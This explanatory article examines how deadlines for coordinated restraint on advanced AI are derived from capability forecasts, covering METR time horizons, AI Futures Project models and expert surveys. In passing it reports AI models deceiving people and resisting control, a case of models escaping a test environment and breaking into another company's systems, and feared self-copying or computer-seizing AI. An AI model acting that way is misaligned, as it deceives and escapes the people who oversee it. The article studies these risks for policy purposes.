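# Deadlines for coordinated action on advanced AI: how they are derived from AI timelines and whether they are justified

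## What a deadline for AI coordination claims

A deadline for AI coordination is a date by which, according to the people who set it, governments or AI developers must have agreed to restrain the most advanced AI, or must have brought such an agreement into force. Since 2025, campaigners, researchers and the heads of AI companies have published several appeals for restraint. Some call for a ban, others for a list of forbidden uses, a slower rate of progress, or, for now, only the means to slow down later. A few of these appeals give a year, but most describe action only as urgent.

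A deadline is usually based on an AI timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Careful forecasters give a probability distribution over years because nobody knows the exact year. A timeline alone doesn't justify a deadline. Someone who expects machines to outthink every human by 2030 may still believe that a treaty would do no good, and a person who doesn't expect them until 2045 may want talks to start now because they think treaties of this kind take decades.

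Timelines mostly concern two levels of capability. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and forecasters who use stricter ones tend to predict later dates, so an AGI date means little unless the forecaster says what would count as AGI. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public call for a ban, gives almost the same definition in its preamble.

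### The argument, premise by premise

Hardly anyone who names a deadline writes the reasoning out in full. Reconstructed, it goes like this:

1. AI with some dangerous capability arrives around a date D.
2. Coordination among the developers or governments concerned would reduce the danger.
3. Coordination takes a lead time L, which covers negotiating the terms, building the means of checking that others comply, and bringing the agreement into force.
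4. Nobody can improvise the coordination after the capability has arrived.

So the work must start by D − L, the latest start date.

Suppose D is 2031 and L is four years, so work has to start by 2027. If the capability arrives in 2033 instead, the latest start date moves to 2029. If the forecast is right but the diplomats need six years, the latest start date was 2025, which has already passed. The date moves one year later for each year the capability is delayed, and one year earlier for each year added to the lead time. Even if each estimate is accurate to within two years, the latest start date could fall anywhere from 2023 to 2031, an eight-year range.

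Anyone checking a deadline should therefore examine L as carefully as D, which campaigners do not always do. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, has the plainest date of the recent appeals. Its signatories, among them 11 former heads of state and ministers, want an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning specific prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI. The organisers explain the choice of year almost wholly with evidence about D: models that have deceived people or resisted control, the rapid improvement of AI at coding, and expert forecasts, reported by Google DeepMind in 2024, that AI could become able to copy itself across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. They do not estimate L. Their list of precedents, from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the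 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, gives the year of each treaty but not how long it took. They launched the call in September 2025 and want working rules by December 2026, which implies a lead time of about fifteen months.

Anyone who fills in D must also say what arrives, and the recent calls differ on this more than their similar tone suggests. The red lines campaign is concerned with several dangers, including self-copying AI. The Future of Life Institute worries about superintelligence, which it describes as the stated goal of many leading companies for "the coming decade". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by employees of AI companies, focuses on the automation of AI research, because AI that builds better AI could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to follow it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shares that fear in *We Must Pace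 the Frontier* (2026). He also worries about a nearer danger, a swarm of AI agents that takes over computers across the internet, which he puts 6 to 12 months away. These events could lie years apart, so showing that superintelligence is distant does not refute a deadline based on self-copying AI.

Amodei thinks that the idea of slowing down AI development "made little sense" in 2023, when it first got wide attention, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers anything about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in instructive ways, and he now believes that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.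 If he is right, coordination on a slowdown can come too early to be useful as well as too late. The "window" for coordination, meaning the period in which it is both possible and useful, would then have opened some time after 2023, though most discussion of the window is about when it will close.

The benefit also depends on the kind of coordination proposed. In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply to a pause by America alone, and he asks Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that all the relevant countries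 joined. The request is fair, because the deadlines are for agreements, and an objection to stopping unilaterally doesn't apply to those. Amodei's other two reasons, which he argues for least, would still apply to a joint pause.

Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), objects from the opposite side. He describes a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who won't be saved by slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour and has to stop the car. Häggström and Amodei could agree on D and L to the month and still disagree about whether a given agreement is worth having by then.

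The remaining premise is that coordination cannot be improvised. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, argued this when she signed the employees' statement. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI progress* (2026) that she thinks people cannot reliably build the necessary capabilities during a crisis and should prepare beforehand. Mowshowitz agrees in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), but his claim is weaker. Without groundwork, he expects either no coordination at all or coordination through "much worse mechanisms". If a frightening enough accident could compress four years of diplomacy into one, the latest start date in the example would move from 2027 to 2030. The case for starting in 2027 would then depend on how much worse the hurried agreement would be.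 Song and Mowshowitz are both offering judgements, and they know the AI industry better than they know treaty-making, so history is a better guide to this premise.

### Shortening the lead time in advance

*Pacing the Frontier*, which Song signed, appeared on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its whole request is about preparation. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down. They say that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to do it together.

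In this debate, "pacing" means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Mowshowitz thinks that choosing this word over "pause" or "shutdown" helped make so many signatures possible, as did separating preparing to act from acting now.

The statement drew attention because of its signatories. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200, from companies that normally compete hard with one another. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text as companies. The signatories' seniority is more impressive than their share of each company's staff. In a tally by Andrew Trask that Mowshowitz reproduces, they made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory,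 based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz found Elon Musk's xAI conspicuously missing.

This proposal would shorten L. Suppose, for illustration, that the four years in the example consist of two years to build inspection methods and two years to negotiate. If engineers and officials build the methods now, before anyone has agreed to use them, the remaining lead time is two years, and governments can wait until 2029 to open talks, when they would know more about D. This is also why people with very different timelines could sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know "whether or when" it might be necessary to slow AI down, only that there had to be a plan for how to do it.

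Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, went through the statement clause by clause and complained that its wording is too soft. He called "may need" weaselly in the sentence saying that society "may need the option to buy time", though he granted that getting signatures usually requires such wording. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness is deliberate and correct. Both can be right, because a statement that doesn't commit its signatories to an arrival date for advanced AI can attract more of them but gives governments less reason to hurry.

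### Two ways to misread a date

The latest start date, D − L, is a fact about the world, even if nobody knows it. It depends on how fast the technology advances and how slowly negotiators move. Campaigners, however, choose their deadline, and they have ordinary reasons for preferring one date to another. The red lines organisers sensibly launched their call during the UN General Assembly and planned its steps around the diplomatic calendar, with a summit in India in February 2026, a UN dialogue in Geneva in July and the end of the year as the finish. But when the signatories tell governments to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes" and also by the end of 2026, they make two claims, and the second does not follow from the first. If 2026 ends without an agreement, the campaign will have missed its target, but whether the window has closed will still depend on D and L.

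It also matters whether a deadline marks the start of negotiations or the date the rules take effect. The text that people signed calls for an agreement to be operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. In the organisers' list of next steps, the end of 2026 is when a UN resolution could invite negotiations or a group of willing states could launch them. With a lead time of four years, those negotiations would put rules in force at the end of 2030. Given how the organisers describe the danger, with a median forecast of 2027 for self-copying AI, only the earlier date would be in time.

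The other misreading confuses the deadline for reaching an agreement with the agreement's term, which is how long it lasts. The six months in the 2023 open letter calling for a pause were a term. The year 2040 in *AI 2040: Plan A* is the end of a term. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal. The American and Chinese governments reach one in 2029, eleven years before the date in the title, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

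The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for ending a ban but no deadline for starting one. Bloomberg, in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), reported its release on 22 October 2025, with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the first signatories. The number of signatories has since passed 71,000. They want a ban on developing superintelligence to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports going ahead. They leave the reader to infer that the ban should start sooner rather than later. Nobody can say when scientists will agree, so the ban might last five years or a century.

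American legislators have gone further. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist. The bill would be a national law rather than an international agreement, but it too contains terms for the restraint and no forecast of D.

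### What the recent calls say about time

| Call | Published | What its authors want | Wording on time | Deadline for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | September 2025 | International agreement on red lines, operational and with enforcement | "by the end of 2026" | End of 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | October 2025 | Prohibition on developing superintelligence | "not lifted before there is" scientific consensus and public buy-in | None |
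| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build the tools for pacing | "may need the option to buy time" | None |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | July 2026 | A deal between the US and China to delay superintelligence | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | 2029, within a recommended scenario |
| Amodei, first essay | September 2026 | Outside evaluators inside AI companies; coordination among democracies; global coordination | "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" | None attached to the three steps |
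| Amodei, second essay | November 2026 | US legislation on five principles, including speed limits on AI that improves AI | "slow down enough to navigate it safely" | None attached to the five principles |

Only the red lines campaigners demand an agreement by a set date. Plan A uses 2029 in a scenario of how things could go well. That is a weaker claim than a demand, but it still commits Plan A to a view of how late a deal could come and still work.

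A proposal can leave out a date because it ties restraint to what the models can do, as Amodei would rather do. *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* (NDTV Profit, 2026) describes his idea of checkpoints, at which a model that reaches a defined capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance. This capability trigger works without anyone forecasting D. Somebody still has to write the rule and set up the tests before a model reaches the threshold, so the approach still requires lead time. Amodei appeals to "the urgency of the situation today" when he argues that federal law should set a minimum for safety and not a maximum.

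Urgency of this kind is hard to check because it fits almost any timeline. *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks of advanced AI* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes OpenAI's endorsement of the employees' statement, in which the company expected a need to pace AI "at some point in the future". That could mean 2027 or 2060. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, was more specific. In a comment that Mowshowitz collected, he noted that many experts consider an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI improves AI) plausible within two years, and concluded that work on verifiable international coordination should start now. If D is the end of those two years, in the middle of 2028, and the lead time is four years as in the example, the latest start date was in 2024.

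## Estimating when dangerous AI arrives

Wolfe's figure of two years is one guess at D, the date dangerous AI arrives. To estimate D, forecasters pick something they can measure or ask about today, decide what level of it would matter, and estimate when AI will reach that level. Some extend a trend in test results. The AI Futures Project models how AI might speed up its own development. Others survey experts or collect predictions from the public. Their central dates range from 2027 to 2116, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they count as arrival.

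### Extending the trend in task length

The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of around 110 minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI works. When a model succeeds at a two-hour task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

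According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Then it runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures. If t is the length of a task, the fitted chance of success is

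p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t)),

where a and b are numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. The chance is exactly one half when a = b·log₂ t, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b).

A single horizon figure covers a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

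METR found that the horizons of successive models grew roughly exponentially with release date, doubling at regular intervals. The 2025 paper put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at four months, and his colleague Eli Lifland estimated it at four and a half.

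Anyone can turn a doubling time into a date:

time = doubling time × log₂(target / start).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons. This example starts from 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026. A target of one month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is 10.4 times the starting horizon, or 3.4 doublings away. At four months per doubling, reaching it takes about 14 months. A work year of 2,000 hours is 125 times the starting horizon, or 7.0 doublings away.

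| Target horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 10 months: January 2027 | 14 months: May 2027 | 24 months: March 2028 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 20 months: November 2027 | 28 months: July 2028 | 49 months: April 2030 |

The choice of doubling time moves the work-year date by almost two and a half years. To test whether progress has sped up, the research institute Epoch AI fitted several curves to the history of four capability measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) and checked how well each curve predicted data that hadn't been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The seven-month average doubling time includes years before those models existed, so the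 faster rates are better guides to the near future, unless the gains from reasoning models run out.

The starting value is less certain than it looks. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because few of its tasks were long enough to separate the best models from each other. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the starting point is uncertain by about 15 months.

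Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans add further uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for these errors. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so it is more certain than the horizons themselves.

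Extrapolation also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that this did not hold for short tasks. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI than tasks of 2 minutes, so a small improvement in ability could take a model from one to the other. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose with task length in close to the regular way that METR assumes, which gives some support to an extrapolation that begins at 16 hours.

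METR has since added much longer tasks. The full title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article about the update, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. When METR has a better starting value that it trusts, that value can replace the 16 hours in the formula without changing the rest of the calculation.

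### Why a time horizon is not an arrival date

If the four-month rate holds and a model reaches a work-month horizon in May 2027, that model would complete about half of a set of month-long test tasks, nearly all of them in software. This result would not establish whether an AI company could do without its programmers or whether the model could escape its developers' control.

METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do everyone's job. The people it times start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so they take longer than someone who already knows it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. And METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The models did substantially worse when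 METR's researchers judged the work as a whole and not just by automatic tests.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method beyond software to fields such as self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A date estimated from software tasks may therefore be years too early for other work, and it could be too late for a danger that requires only a narrow skill.

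AI models seem particularly weak at judgement. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff scored the results and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check so quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice. An AI that automates AI research would need to make such choices or rely on people to keep making them.

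OpenAI has published figures on how its coding agents perform on real work inside the company, which the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The results depend heavily on the kind of work, with a success rate of 79% for monitoring the training of models but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so the rise doesn't measure the models alone.

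A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours at best, while METR estimated 16 hours or more for a model evaluated half a year earlier. If the horizon is three hours in October 2026 and still doubles every four months, it reaches one work month in September 2028 instead of May 2027, and one work year in late 2029. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using the same company's data, that the trend in real work is slower than the trend on tests. If so, even these dates may be early.

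The last difficulty is that nobody knows which horizon would make a model dangerous, or which would make programmers dispensable. Kokotajlo's median requirement for replacing programmers was an 80% horizon of three years, but he lowered it to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. That change removes 1.6 doublings. At his rate of one doubling every four months, it brings the date forward by about six months without any change in the trend. The AI Futures Project has since said that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

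### From an automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project avoids some of this by defining its milestones by what an AI company would choose to do. An automated coder exists when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists, roughly, when the company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group uses "AGI" to mean "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and comes before superintelligence.

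The group's model first estimates when the automated coder arrives, then simulates the takeoff, the period in which AI does more and more of the research and so speeds it up. The model's main input is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted upwards as better software gets more out of the same machines. Until 2026, the forecasters relied on METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

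In August 2026 the forecasters added two other estimation methods. The first uses the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many test results. The forecasters extend that relation until revenue reaches a level that they guess would go with an automated coder. The second method, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

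In the uplift method, the group tracks uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means no help, and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20x for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the automated coder arrives around May 2028.

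The result depends strongly on the estimate of present uplift. Anthropic employees surveyed in April gave an average estimate of 4x, but Kokotajlo thinks people in such surveys overrate the help they get. A METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. If present uplift were 1.04x, uplift minus one would have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings, and the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2030.

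All three methods gave similar dates in August, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasts would be, because the same few people chose the numbers for each method. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

In April, before these additions, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The timing of the later stages depends on the speed of takeoff. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article on the Japanese site @IT, gives the central dates from the December 2025 version as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, a little over three years later. The forecasters also adjust the takeoff by hand. Brendan Halstead, a third member of the group, gives a 25% chance that unforeseen steps that can't be done in parallel would stretch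 the time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI to at least six months.

In November, the group moved its dates much earlier because of a METR study of Anthropic. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

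Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was already progressing at 1.7 times its historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of reaching that pace by November below 4%. They all now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

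They reached 2027 by several methods. One assumed that the recent rate of progress continues and estimated when AI would have enough "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. This gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated their uncertainty about the inputs. Extending the employees' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. They also took the trajectories from their full model and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Among these, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because growth from May to November was then slower than in a typical trajectory that met only the November condition.

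Nearly all of this movement comes from one study of one company. METR measured progress on "well specified tasks", the kind models do best. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give and that METR's own team disagreed on some points. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. Lifland and his colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The November dates are the newest and use evidence earlier forecasters lacked, but a correction to that study could move them back again.

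The same post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Its argument depends on the forecast and on the beliefs that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and that China could probably steal the method of training one.

### Asking experts and the public

Surveys produce later dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, review them in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). They rely on a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2047, but it was 2116 when the question was about the full automation of labour.

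The answers to the two questions are 69 years apart, but machines that outperform people at every task could presumably take over every job, so the researchers must have been reacting partly to the wording. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of a single definition can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey was published in October 2025, but the researchers answered it in 2023, before there were reasoning models. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was already 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

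A median can also depend on a condition that people omit when they quote it. Suppose an expert gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a median arrival date of 2060. She then gives AGI only a 35% chance of arriving by 2060, so her median without the condition is later than 2060.

The dates are earlier on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts and build a track record. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on capability thresholds, such as the site's criteria for "weak" and "strong" AGI, have dropped from 50 years away to about five, counted from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. They also report that prediction markets have central estimates in the 2030s.

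| What has to exist | Forecaster | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder: the company would rather lose its engineers than AI coding | AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the company would prefer AI alone to the best human team without AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | During 2027 |
| AGI by capability thresholds such as Metaculus's | Forecasts reported by Sarma and colleagues | About five years from 2025 |
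| Machines that outperform humans at every task | Researchers surveyed in 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | Researchers surveyed in 2023 | 2116 |

The dates mostly get later as the definitions get broader. An automated coder has to do one kind of work in one kind of company, while a machine that outperforms humans at every task also has to beat good lawyers, managers and psychotherapists. A single occupation that is hard to automate could delay that date by years. One exception to the pattern is the superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to achieve than the automated coder but has an earlier date, only because its forecast is seven months newer.

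Kokotajlo's mid-2028 and the surveyed researchers' 2047 therefore do not directly contradict each other, but definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* are concerned about the automation of AI research, and the superhuman AI researcher is the table's closest match to that concern. A forecast that AI won't outdo people at every task until 2047 should not reassure them much.

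The forecasts also differ in whether they allow for a deliberate slowdown. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Metaculus users predict what will actually happen, so their forecasts account for the chance that governments step in. Setting a deadline requires D, the arrival date if nobody coordinates, and only the first kind of forecast estimates it. If a forecaster expects AGI in 2040 because she is confident of a treaty in 2028, it is circular to cite her forecast as proof that the treaty can wait.

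### Using the early part of the distribution

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the capability is 50% likely to have arrived. If governments plan to have an agreement in force on that date, they take a 50% chance of being too late, a risk few people would accept in a safety measure.

Halstead's run of the AI Futures Project's model, published in August, gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He considered this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which leaves a 20% chance that it comes after January 2035 or never. These chances apply only if nobody deliberately slows down.

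In the example with a four-year lead time, if negotiators had begun in January 2026, the rules would take force in January 2030. Halstead's August figures give a 60% chance that the automated coder would arrive before then. If negotiators begin in January 2031, the rules take force in 2035 and the chance of being late rises to 80%. Starting then isn't pointless, because there is still a 20% chance that the agreement would come first. Halstead's figures are probably too low now, as he has since joined the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

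To set a deadline, a planner first chooses an acceptable chance of being late, ε. Let t(ε) be the date by which the capability has arrived with probability ε. The agreement must be in force by t(ε), so the latest start date is t(ε) − L, where L is the lead time. Using the median arrival date means setting ε at 50%. A more cautious planner might choose 10%, and would have to start earlier by the number of years between the 10% and 50% dates.

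The November forecasts show that a median can leave out a substantial chance of earlier arrival. The member of the group who gives top-expert-dominating AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028 must have a median in 2028 or later. A minister who heard only that median might aim for an agreement at the start of 2028 and believe it would be in time, even though the forecaster sees a 35% chance that the AI would arrive first.

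A median forecast does not show how likely AGI is to arrive early. Two experts could both have a median of 2050, while one gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030 and the other gives it 15%. The second expert has far more reason to want early talks. A survey meant to inform a deadline should therefore ask directly for the chance of arrival within the next few years.

The average date is even less suitable. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that its distribution has a long right tail, meaning that it gives some probability to dates far in the future. This is partly because the group expects growth in computing power and the human research workforce to slow over time. Those late dates pull the average later without making an early arrival less likely. The tail also means that uncertainty may grow if progress is slower than expected, because the remaining probability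 spreads over more years.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise governments not to plan around a single date. They want officials to prepare for AI that arrives early in the same way that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely it is. This removes the need to agree on the exact probability, but it doesn't settle how small ε should be. That depends on the downsides of an early agreement and how bad a late one would be, and as Sarma and colleagues point out, two officials who accept identical forecasts may still disagree about what to do.

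## How reliable the forecasts are

A planner who accepts a 10% chance of being late is relying on a forecaster's estimate of that probability, and no one can check a forecast for 2030 until then. But readers can check how the forecaster's shorter-term predictions turned out, whether the tests behind the forecast can still measure today's models, and whether success on those tests means a model can do real work. It also helps to know who benefits if people believe the forecast date.

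### How earlier predictions turned out

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has the most detailed record. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The scenario also made numerical predictions for 2025, which the group scored in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The table gives three of them.

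| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading AI company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

For each prediction, the forecasters calculated a pace by dividing the speed of real progress by the speed in the scenario. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months, but it took about six, so the pace was roughly a third. The average pace across categories of prediction was about 65%. The forecasters averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they didn't want one topic to dominate. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%.

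The start of 2027 was about 21 months away when the scenario appeared. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the progress expected in those months would take about 32 months, so AI would take over coding at the end of 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecasters moved the whole takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

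By August 2026 the forecasters put the pace of progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's and used 75% as their working figure. Part of the improvement may come from a change in what they counted, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss. The forecasters were also grading their own predictions, but they did report some embarrassing errors, such as the prediction that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

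METR's study of Anthropic then suggested that the *AI 2027* scenario was too slow. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, while METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were already rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures measure slightly different things, but Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the study to mean that progress is several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that the finding surprised METR's team, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

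Kokotajlo's dates have also moved in both directions. In late 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, his forecast moved from about 2027 to about 2030. By November 2026 he expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The milestones aren't identical, but a government that recalculated its latest start date from each forecast would have postponed it by about three years and then brought it forward again within roughly a year.

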